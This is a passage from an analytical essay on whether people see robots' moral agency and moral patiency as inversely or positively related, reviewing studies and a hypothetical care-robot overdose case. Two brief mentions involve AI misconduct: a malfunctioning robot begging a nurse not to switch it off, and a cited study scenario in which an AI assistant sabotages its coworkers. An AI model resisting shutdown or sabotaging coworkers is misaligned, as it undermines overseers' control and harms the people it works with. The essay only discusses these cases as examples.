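An observer with a G of 4 and a D of 1 would rate the robot 5 for agency and 3 for patiency. A more sceptical observer with a G of 2 and the same D would rate it 3 for agency and 1 for patiency.

Observers differ in both G and D. Differences in G push the two ratings in the same direction, and differences in D push them apart, so the covariance of A and P is Var G − Var D, where Var is the variance across observers. If G and D are uncorrelated, A and P each have a variance of Var G + Var D. Dividing the covariance by that variance gives the correlation:

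r = (Var G − Var D) / (Var G + Var D)

Suppose G has a variance of 3 and D a variance of 1. The correlation is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = +.50. If G has a variance of 1 and D a variance of 5, it is (1 − 5) / (1 + 5) = −.67. (Gray and Wegner also found −.67 across their 14 targets, but the variances here are made up.)

Suppose observers in the first case learn that the robot has rescued a child, and this raises everyone's D by half a point. Each observer's agency rating rises by half a point and their patiency rating falls by the same amount, as typecasting predicts. But the differences between observers stay the same, so the correlation is still +.50.

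An experiment could easily miss this effect. Each rating has a standard deviation of 2 in the first case, so half a point is a quarter of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 250 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. With about 65 per group, as in the study of Atlas and Spot, they would detect it less than a third of the time. Swiderska and Küster planned their first and third experiments to detect effects about twice as large.

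The same formula works across entities. In the 2007 survey, the "how much mind" axis accounted for about 88% of the variance and the "agent versus patient" axis for about 8%, which gives a correlation of (88 − 8) / (88 + 8) = .83, close to the roughly .90 that a reanalysis found. The survey's characters varied enormously in G. Gray and Wegner's 14 targets in Study 2 were all people, who presumably vary much less, and the correlation across them was negative.

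### Do people disagree more about robots?

Under the model, one reason robots might produce positive correlations is that people disagree much more about whether a robot has a mind than about whether an adult human does. Almost everyone agrees that an adult human has one, so G should vary little when people judge a man and more when they judge a robot. If D varies about as much for robots as for humans, the correlation should be more positive for robots.

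This explanation is testable, and the existing evidence is mostly against it. In Banks's second study, the four ratings correlated slightly more strongly for the woman than for the robot. When students met them in person, the combined scores also varied less for the robot (standard deviation 1.02) than for the woman (1.24), though with about 21 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

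Swiderska and Küster's third experiment allows another check, with ratings of agency and experience standing in for A and P. The standard deviations were 1.25 and 1.38 for the robots and 1.32 for both ratings of the humans. Squaring and adding them gives a total variance of about 3.5 for the robots and for the humans. G could therefore have varied more for the robots only if D varied less. The paper does not report the correlation between agency and experience, which is needed to separate the variance of G from that of D. Participants may also have doubted the animated humans' minds as well as the robots'.

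The model fits the evidence better if the studies disagree mainly because of their methods, not because some concern humans and others robots. When Gray and Wegner had participants compare Michael with Jeffrey, someone who grants a lot of mind to people in general would have granted it to both men, so G cancels out and only the difference in D remains. Random assignment has a similar effect because it puts generous and sceptical observers in both groups. A correlation across observers still includes all the variation in G, which would explain why Banks found a positive relation for the woman as well as for the robot.

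But this doesn't explain why Ladak and colleagues found that people had more concern for AIs that act on moral judgments, since they varied the AIs' features at random. Their result fits the model if acting on moral judgments also makes an AI seem to have more of a mind. For example, a rescue that raised G by one point and D by half a point would raise agency by 1.5 points and patiency by 0.5.

This flexibility is a weakness, because a defender of typecasting could explain away any positive result by claiming that G had risen. An experiment would have to hold G roughly constant. For example, one robot could pull a child out of a pond and another a log of the same size. Both show the same strength and skill, but only the first does something clearly good for someone else. Typecasting predicts that the first robot will seem less able to feel. Rescuing a child might still suggest an understanding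 of danger, so the researchers would also need to check that participants thought the two robots equally intelligent.

### Halo effects and agreeing with everything

Banks describes a halo effect as one positive judgment casting a positive light on the whole target. Someone who likes a robot may then rate it high for morality, feeling and trustworthiness without considering each one. This is different from attributing more mind to the robot, but it would also produce a positive correlation between these ratings.

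The halo explanation fits the animated attackers, who scored lower than the rescuers on everything from planning to feelings. It fits the pictures less well, because the robot with the club scored slightly higher on experience than the robot that did nothing.

The strongest form of halo effect would leave only one underlying judgment behind all four ratings. The factor analysis in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* is evidence against this, because it only weakly supported models with one or two qualities instead of four. A weaker halo effect could still raise all four ratings somewhat.

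Another possible cause is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. All 18 statements in the patiency scale listed in the HRI Scale Database are worded so that agreement means more patiency. Banks's four statements about Ray are also all worded so that agreeing means attributing something to it. The more a person tends to agree with statements in general, the higher they will score on both sets.

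Researchers can check for acquiescence with Banks's full agency scale because its dependency items are scored in reverse. Someone who agrees with everything would say both that the robot has a sense of right and wrong and that it can only do what humans program it to do. Acquiescence should therefore make patiency correlate more positively with the morality items than with the reversed dependency items.

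Tanibe and colleagues used simpler checks. They mixed in the statement "I have not lied at all in my life" and excluded anyone who agreed with it, as well as anyone who denied that harming others or stealing is generally wrong. Only three people failed, but the checks would catch only extreme cases of acquiescence.

Neither check is needed when each participant rates many targets, because the correlation can be calculated within each participant's answers. A habit of giving everyone high ratings raises all of a participant's answers equally, so it can't affect that correlation. Gray and Wegner still found a negative correlation in Study 2 when they calculated it this way.

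The 2025 survey data would allow the same analysis. Each participant rated about seven AIs on average, which is enough to estimate how moral agency and moral patiency are related within each person. A correlation based on seven ratings is imprecise, but averaging over 975 people would help.

Acquiescence can't explain all the positive results. It should be equally common in randomly assigned groups, so it doesn't explain why describing Corion as autonomous made it seem more able to feel. It also doesn't explain Ladak and colleagues' result, because their participants chose between two AIs and had no statements to agree with.

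### Little room for feelings to fall

People attribute so little feeling to robots that a further drop may not show up. Before repeating the George experiment, Wieringa and colleagues asked 75 people to rate different versions of the robot. The version described as having no emotional abilities received an average rating for feelings of 1.48 on a scale from 1 to 7. If a good deed had made every participant give the lowest possible rating, the average would have fallen by only 0.48 points.

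Such a floor effect could hide typecasting when a robot does good or harm. It explains positive correlations less convincingly, because it leaves little variation in the ratings to correlate. At most, a floor could make a correlation slightly more positive, because a complete sceptic rates a robot 1 for both agency and patiency and so can't favour either.

In earlier research, people with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness, credited humans and animals with less experience, but the link did not appear for robots. Tanibe and colleagues suspected a floor effect, meaning that the robot ratings were too low to vary much. The link did appear in the HK-12 study (p < .001), so its ratings had enough room to vary. Floor effects therefore depend on the robot and how researchers describe it.

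They are also less of a problem for the other half of typecasting, in which a robot seems less of an agent when it seems more of a patient. The version of George with emotional abilities scored 3.25 for feelings, far above the version without them. It scored 4.24 for the capacity to think and act, compared with 3.90 for the unemotional version. Agency ratings therefore had plenty of room to fall, but the average was slightly higher, though not significantly (p = .31). With only 75 people, the comparison could still have missed a modest decrease.

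Ratings of humans have the opposite problem. In the 2025 survey, an adult human averaged 96.93 out of 100 for experience, so an experiment would have little room to raise the rating. Gray and Wegner avoided this by having participants compare Michael and Jeffrey. Participants who saw no difference chose the middle of the scale, so answers could move in either direction. The same question would work less well for two robots, because anyone who thinks that neither robot can feel pain will choose "Can't decide" whatever the robots have done.

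### "Can feel pain" and "should be respected"

The studies also disagree about what makes something a moral patient. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) distinguishes whether a robot *can* be a moral patient, which depends on its properties, from whether it *should* be one, which depends on how people ought to treat it. A question about whether a robot feels pain therefore measures a property, not whether people think the robot should be treated with respect.

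Suppose people see a robot that saves a child as less sensitive to pain but more deserving of respect. A study that measures only perceived sensitivity to pain will show an inverse relation between moral agency and moral patiency, while one that measures only respect will show a positive relation. This difference in measures alone could explain some of the conflict between the human and robot research.

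Moral patiency is not always defined separately from agency. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* notes that some accounts base patiency on emotion or consciousness, while others base it on autonomy, interactivity or the pursuit of goals. An observer who holds the second kind of view will see a more autonomous robot as more of a patient. This positive relation between agency and patiency would follow from the observer's definition of patiency, so it would not show whether people typecast robots.

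But the choice of measure can't explain the whole conflict. In her 2024 video studies, Banks asked about pain, as Gray and Wegner had, and still found a positive correlation.

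## What an inverse or a positive relation would mean for robots

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home wrongly decides that a resident, Mrs. Bell, has missed her evening pills, and gives her a second dose that puts her in hospital. A week later, her son breaks the robot's arm with a chair. People who hear the story will judge how much the robot is to blame for the overdose and how wrong it was to break its arm. Their judgments may depend on how the home has described the robot.

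| What the home emphasizes | If the relation is inverse | If the relation is positive |
|---|---|---|
| The robot makes its own decisions | More blame for the overdose, less concern about the arm | More blame, more concern |
| Rough treatment can hurt the robot | Less blame, more concern | More blame, more concern |

### If the relation is inverse

If the relation is inverse, people would feel less sympathy for a robot presented as a responsible decision-maker, even when it did good. If the robot had noticed a dangerous prescription and saved Mrs. Bell's life, people would mind its broken arm less than if it only carried trays. Similarly, Gray and Wegner's participants assigned more pain to saints than to a radiology technician. The best evidence on AI points the other way. Ladak and colleagues' participants were more reluctant to harm an AI that acted on moral judgments.

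A home could protect its staff from blame by describing the robot as an expert that decides for itself. The family would then blame the robot, and few people would object if the home scrapped it. The son could use the same description to defend himself, because breaking a culprit's arm seems less wrong than breaking a helper's.

A manufacturer might want to give the robot large eyes and a frightened voice to make it seem less to blame. But dyadic completion implies that people who see Mrs. Bell as a victim will look for someone who harmed her. If they excuse the robot, they may blame the nurse on duty, the home or the manufacturer. The nurse is probably the most likely to be blamed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this problem, in which the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame.

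### If the relation is positive

If the relation is positive, one cue of mind, such as a name or an expressive face, would raise blame, concern and trust together. This would suit an unscrupulous company even better than an inverse relation, which would force it to choose between a robot that takes the blame and one that customers care about. The same face would do both, and would also make families more willing to let the robot handle the pills.

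There is some evidence that trust is part of the pattern. In the 2022 video experiment, people who saw the robot as more of a moral patient also trusted it more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, cites a study in which people who thought an AI was more capable of feeling also trusted its decisions in moral dilemmas more. Both findings are correlations, so they don't show that a frightened voice would make anyone trust a robot with medication. If it did, they would be trusting the robot for a bad reason, because the voice has nothing to do with whether the robot can keep track of doses.

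People could also protect a robot for weak reasons. A nurse might hesitate to switch off a malfunctioning robot because it begged her not to. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites research in which people were more reluctant to sacrifice machines they saw as having a mind. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* describes work by the legal scholar Mamak on how concern for a robot's well-being could conflict with the law.

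A positive relation in first impressions might not last after the overdose. Participants in *The AI Double Standard* had less moral concern for an assistant after it sabotaged its coworkers. A name and a face could therefore lead people to care about the robot and trust it at first, and make it easier for them to be angry at it later.

### Who gets the blame

Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for an AI's moral violations among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each participant judged three of five cases based on real incidents, including one in which an AI put people of high social status first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. On average, participants gave the AI 8% of the responsibility, the programmer 40%, the company 35% and the government 17%.

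But people who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share. Each extra point of perceived mind on a seven-point scale went with about 4 more percentage points for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. The shares had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to reduce someone else's share, but the programmer's and the government's shares did not change significantly.

Joo also found that, among people who saw the same agency in the AI, those who saw more experience gave it more of the responsibility. Typecasting predicts they would give it less. The experience measure had only two questions, though, and one asked whether the AI had a personality, which isn't the same as being able to suffer.

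Joo then ran experiments in which some participants read a human biography of the AI. One biography described the AI, called Tay, as a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. Joo reports that perceiving a mind in the AI increased blame for it in these studies too. Few companies would give a care robot such a detailed human biography, but many give their products names and voices.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), however, participants held the developer causally responsible when the researchers added one to a story about an AI and its human user. They judged the AI much as before but gave the user lower ratings. If this applies to the care robot, the nurse has good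 reason to mention the manufacturer.

A machine can also shield people from punishment without seeming to have a mind. Feier and colleagues had 149 people solve logic puzzles in a laboratory. Each participant then decided whether another person's payment would depend on the participant's own answers or a substitute's. For some, the substitute was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm with the same error rate and no name, voice or face. The person whose payment was affected could raise or lower the participant's pay by up to €4, depending on the decision and the outcome.

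When the outcome was bad, people who had relied on the algorithm received an average bonus of €1.30, compared with €0.85 for those who had relied on their own work (p = .041). Relying on another person made no significant difference (€0.83 against €0.73). The evidence is weak because the paper includes no test of whether relying on the algorithm helped more than relying on a person. Participants also did not seem to exploit the algorithm's benefit. They handed the task to the algorithm slightly more often than to a human (56% against 46%), but the difference was not significant.

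Blaming a machine can hurt the victim as well. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 American mock jurors each judged two cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a scam with a cloned voice. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

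This could be expensive for Mrs. Bell. Under a rule called contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault receives no compensation. Jurors who first blamed the robot might later decide that she should have questioned the second pill. If her injury cost $100,000 and they shifted 1% of the fault to her, she would receive nothing.

One response would be to hold the robot itself legally liable. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed a status of "electronic persons", under which robots could compensate for damage they cause, according to *Robotics and AI into healthcare from the perspective of European regulation*. The article also describes three ways the law could treat a robot involved in a crime: as the tool of its programmer or user, as the source of a harm that they negligently allowed, or as an offender with intentions of its own. Only the last treats the robot as anything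 like a moral agent, and critics worry that it would protect the humans who ought to be held liable.

### Punishing a robot that can't suffer

Punishment in the ordinary sense needs an offender who is to blame (a moral agent) and has something to lose (a moral patient). If typecasting is true, the more people see a robot as the culprit, the less they will think that a punishment such as breaking its arm hurts it.

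Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. The table shows average ratings on four-point scales that start at 0.

| | AI programs and robots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

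Participants wanted to punish the machines to some extent, although they thought the machines had hardly any awareness. They doubted that punishment would satisfy the need for retribution or deter the machines, and most opposed giving machines the money or physical independence that would make legal punishment possible.

These averages are consistent with typecasting, but also with the simpler explanation that people never thought machines could suffer. Differences between participants fit typecasting less well, because those who believed more strongly in the retributive effect of punishment also wanted more punishment (r = .28). This isn't a direct test, since participants didn't rate how much the machine would suffer.

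Lima and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish a machine may really want to reform it, since participants thought it could learn from its mistakes. But in their data, participants who believed this more strongly did not want to punish the machine any more than the others did (r = −.02).

When a robot causes harm, people look for a guilty party to punish, but the robot isn't a proper object of punishment and perhaps no human is guilty enough. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. Feier and colleagues give the example of Arizona, where people attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers after one killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018.

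### Concern for mistreated robots

Two studies from 2026 examined how people react when someone mistreats a robot. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot. In the other two, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot or a humanoid one while laughing at it.

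Participants felt angrier about the two-legged and humanoid robots than about the spider, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations. They also rated both as more humanlike. The researchers conclude that humanlike design determines whether people extend moral consideration to a robot. But their description of the spider video mentions no laughter, and mockery may make people angry regardless of the robot's shape. The treatment also differed, although pulling off a robot's legs would seem worse than pushing it over.

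Yang and colleagues did not measure perceived agency, so their study can't show whether it rose or fell with concern. Perceived patiency is also hard to infer from the study, because people can be angry about abuse without thinking the robot is a victim. Many participants criticized the abuser's character instead. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Another called the treatment cruel but added that the machine had no feelings. People who condemned Mrs. Bell's son might likewise be thinking of what he could do to a nurse.

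The other study tested the philosopher Robert Sparrow's idea that cruelty to a robot shows real vice but kindness to one doesn't show real virtue. He argues that a virtuous act needs a patient that can feel, while a vicious one doesn't. If ordinary people agree, they should condemn someone for kicking a robot more strongly than they praise someone for a comparable kindness to it.

In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short stories about how people treat robots, with the treatment ranging over ten levels from very wrong to very right. Each of the 146 participants read four stories from one level. They rated the human character's courage, justice, prudence and temperance from 1 to 10, and then how morally permissible the behavior was.

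The researchers fitted several kinds of curve to the relation between the two ratings. A cubic curve fitted best, and because they classify cubic curves as symmetrical, they conclude that people praise kindness to robots as much as they condemn cruelty. But symmetry alone doesn't support this conclusion. Every cubic curve is symmetrical around its own inflection point, and praise and condemnation are equal only if that point lies at the neutral point of both scales. The three questions about permissibility were also a poor measure, with a reliability of only .29.

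The average virtue ratings support the conclusion better than the curves do, because they don't depend on the permissibility questions. Across all four virtues, characters in the worst stories averaged about 3.1 and those in the best about 7.9, both 2.4 points from the midpoint of 5.5. At the second-worst and second-best levels, the averages were about 3.7 and 8.3, so if anything praise was slightly stronger. But each level had only about 15 participants, and the comparison assumes that the researchers matched cruel and kind acts that were equally extreme.

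Wang and colleagues did not measure the robot's perceived agency or patiency either. Equal praise and condemnation would fit dyadic completion if participants saw the robot as a victim in the cruel stories and a beneficiary in the kind ones. But participants may have been judging only the human, since all 24 questions about virtue seemed to measure a single impression of how good that person was.

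### When a machine's work doesn't change its standing

In the first study of *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, seeing pictures made by an AI made no significant difference to the agency or experience people attributed to it. The 140 participants rated the AI's mind either before or after they looked at ten of its pictures. This result does not support the idea that people will respect a machine more once they have seen what it can do, as designers might hope.

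In the second study, 263 people saw the prices that others had supposedly given the pictures. Those who saw inflated prices rated the AI's agency lower than people who had rated its mind before seeing any pictures (1.31 against 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 4). The researchers suggest that overvaluing the pictures lowered the AI's perceived agency. A fairer comparison is with people who saw ordinary prices and also rated the AI after seeing the pictures, and that difference was not significant.

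Participants also answered direct questions about moral standing, such as whether the AI deserves protection, and their answers did not differ significantly between the groups. So even if the drop in agency was real, there is no sign that moral standing rose, as an inverse relation predicts, or fell, as a positive one does. Seeing a picture is also weak contact with a machine, and a resident who sees a care robot every day might respond differently.

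The order of the questions did affect the pictures' value. In the first study, participants who had already rated the AI's mind priced its pictures at about $2,150 on average, while those who priced them first gave about $3,240. The researchers suggest that thinking about the AI's lack of a mind made its work seem less valuable. A nursing home that reminded families that the robot feels nothing might therefore also lower their opinion of its work.

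### Must a moral agent also be a moral patient?

So far the questions about the care robot have been about how people would see it. Whether it really is to blame and whether the son really wronged it are separate from how people see it, and philosophers disagree about how those two questions are related.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be a moral agent without having a mind. It must interact with its surroundings, act without direct prompting, be able to change the rules it acts by, and be able to cause moral good or harm. It doesn't need feelings or free will. Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability for harm, which may justify modifying or disconnecting a machine, from the kind of responsibility a person has. On their view, the care robot could be a moral agent even if nothing could hurt it, though a moral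 agent in this sense need not be able to deserve blame.

Carissa Véliz takes the opposite view in *Moral Zombies* (2021), arguing that an algorithm can't be a moral agent because it isn't sentient. To understand what it means to hurt Mrs. Bell, the robot would have to know what pain is like, and something that feels nothing can't value anything or act for moral reasons. If she is right, every moral agent can suffer and is therefore also a moral patient. The reverse doesn't follow, since a baby can suffer without being a moral agent.

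Both arguments leave open what makes something a moral patient. *Should Robots Have Standing?* traces the usual test to Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason. *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* describes several alternatives. David Gunkel bases moral status on how people respond to another being in a social encounter, and Mark Coeckelbergh argues that robots can have indirect standing because of their value to humans. Kate Darling wants to protect social robots so that cruelty to them doesn't encourage cruelty to people. That would be a reason to stop the son even if the robot were no more a moral patient than the chair.

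Survey results can't settle this dispute. Suppose researchers found a strong inverse relation, so that the more moral agency people saw in a robot, the less they thought it could feel. Floridi and Sanders could say that people were right to see an agent without feelings, while Véliz could reply that people had misjudged either the robot's feelings or its agency. If the relation were positive, Véliz could say that people saw the connection between feeling and morality, while Floridi and Sanders could say that people had imagined feelings where there were none.

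How people respond to robots matters more on Gunkel's view, because it bases moral status on those responses. But a survey can't show that the view is correct. A simple version of it might even imply that a humanoid robot has more moral status than a spider-like one with the same software, which some people would consider a reason to reject the view.

Experiments can still test factual claims that ethical arguments depend on. Darling's argument, for example, is much stronger if people who abuse robots become more likely to abuse other people. Some of Yang and colleagues' participants feared this, but testing it would require following what people do after they mistreat a robot.

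The psychology also matters if Véliz is right and someone builds a robot that is a moral agent. That robot would be able to suffer, and people who typecast it as an agent would underestimate its suffering.
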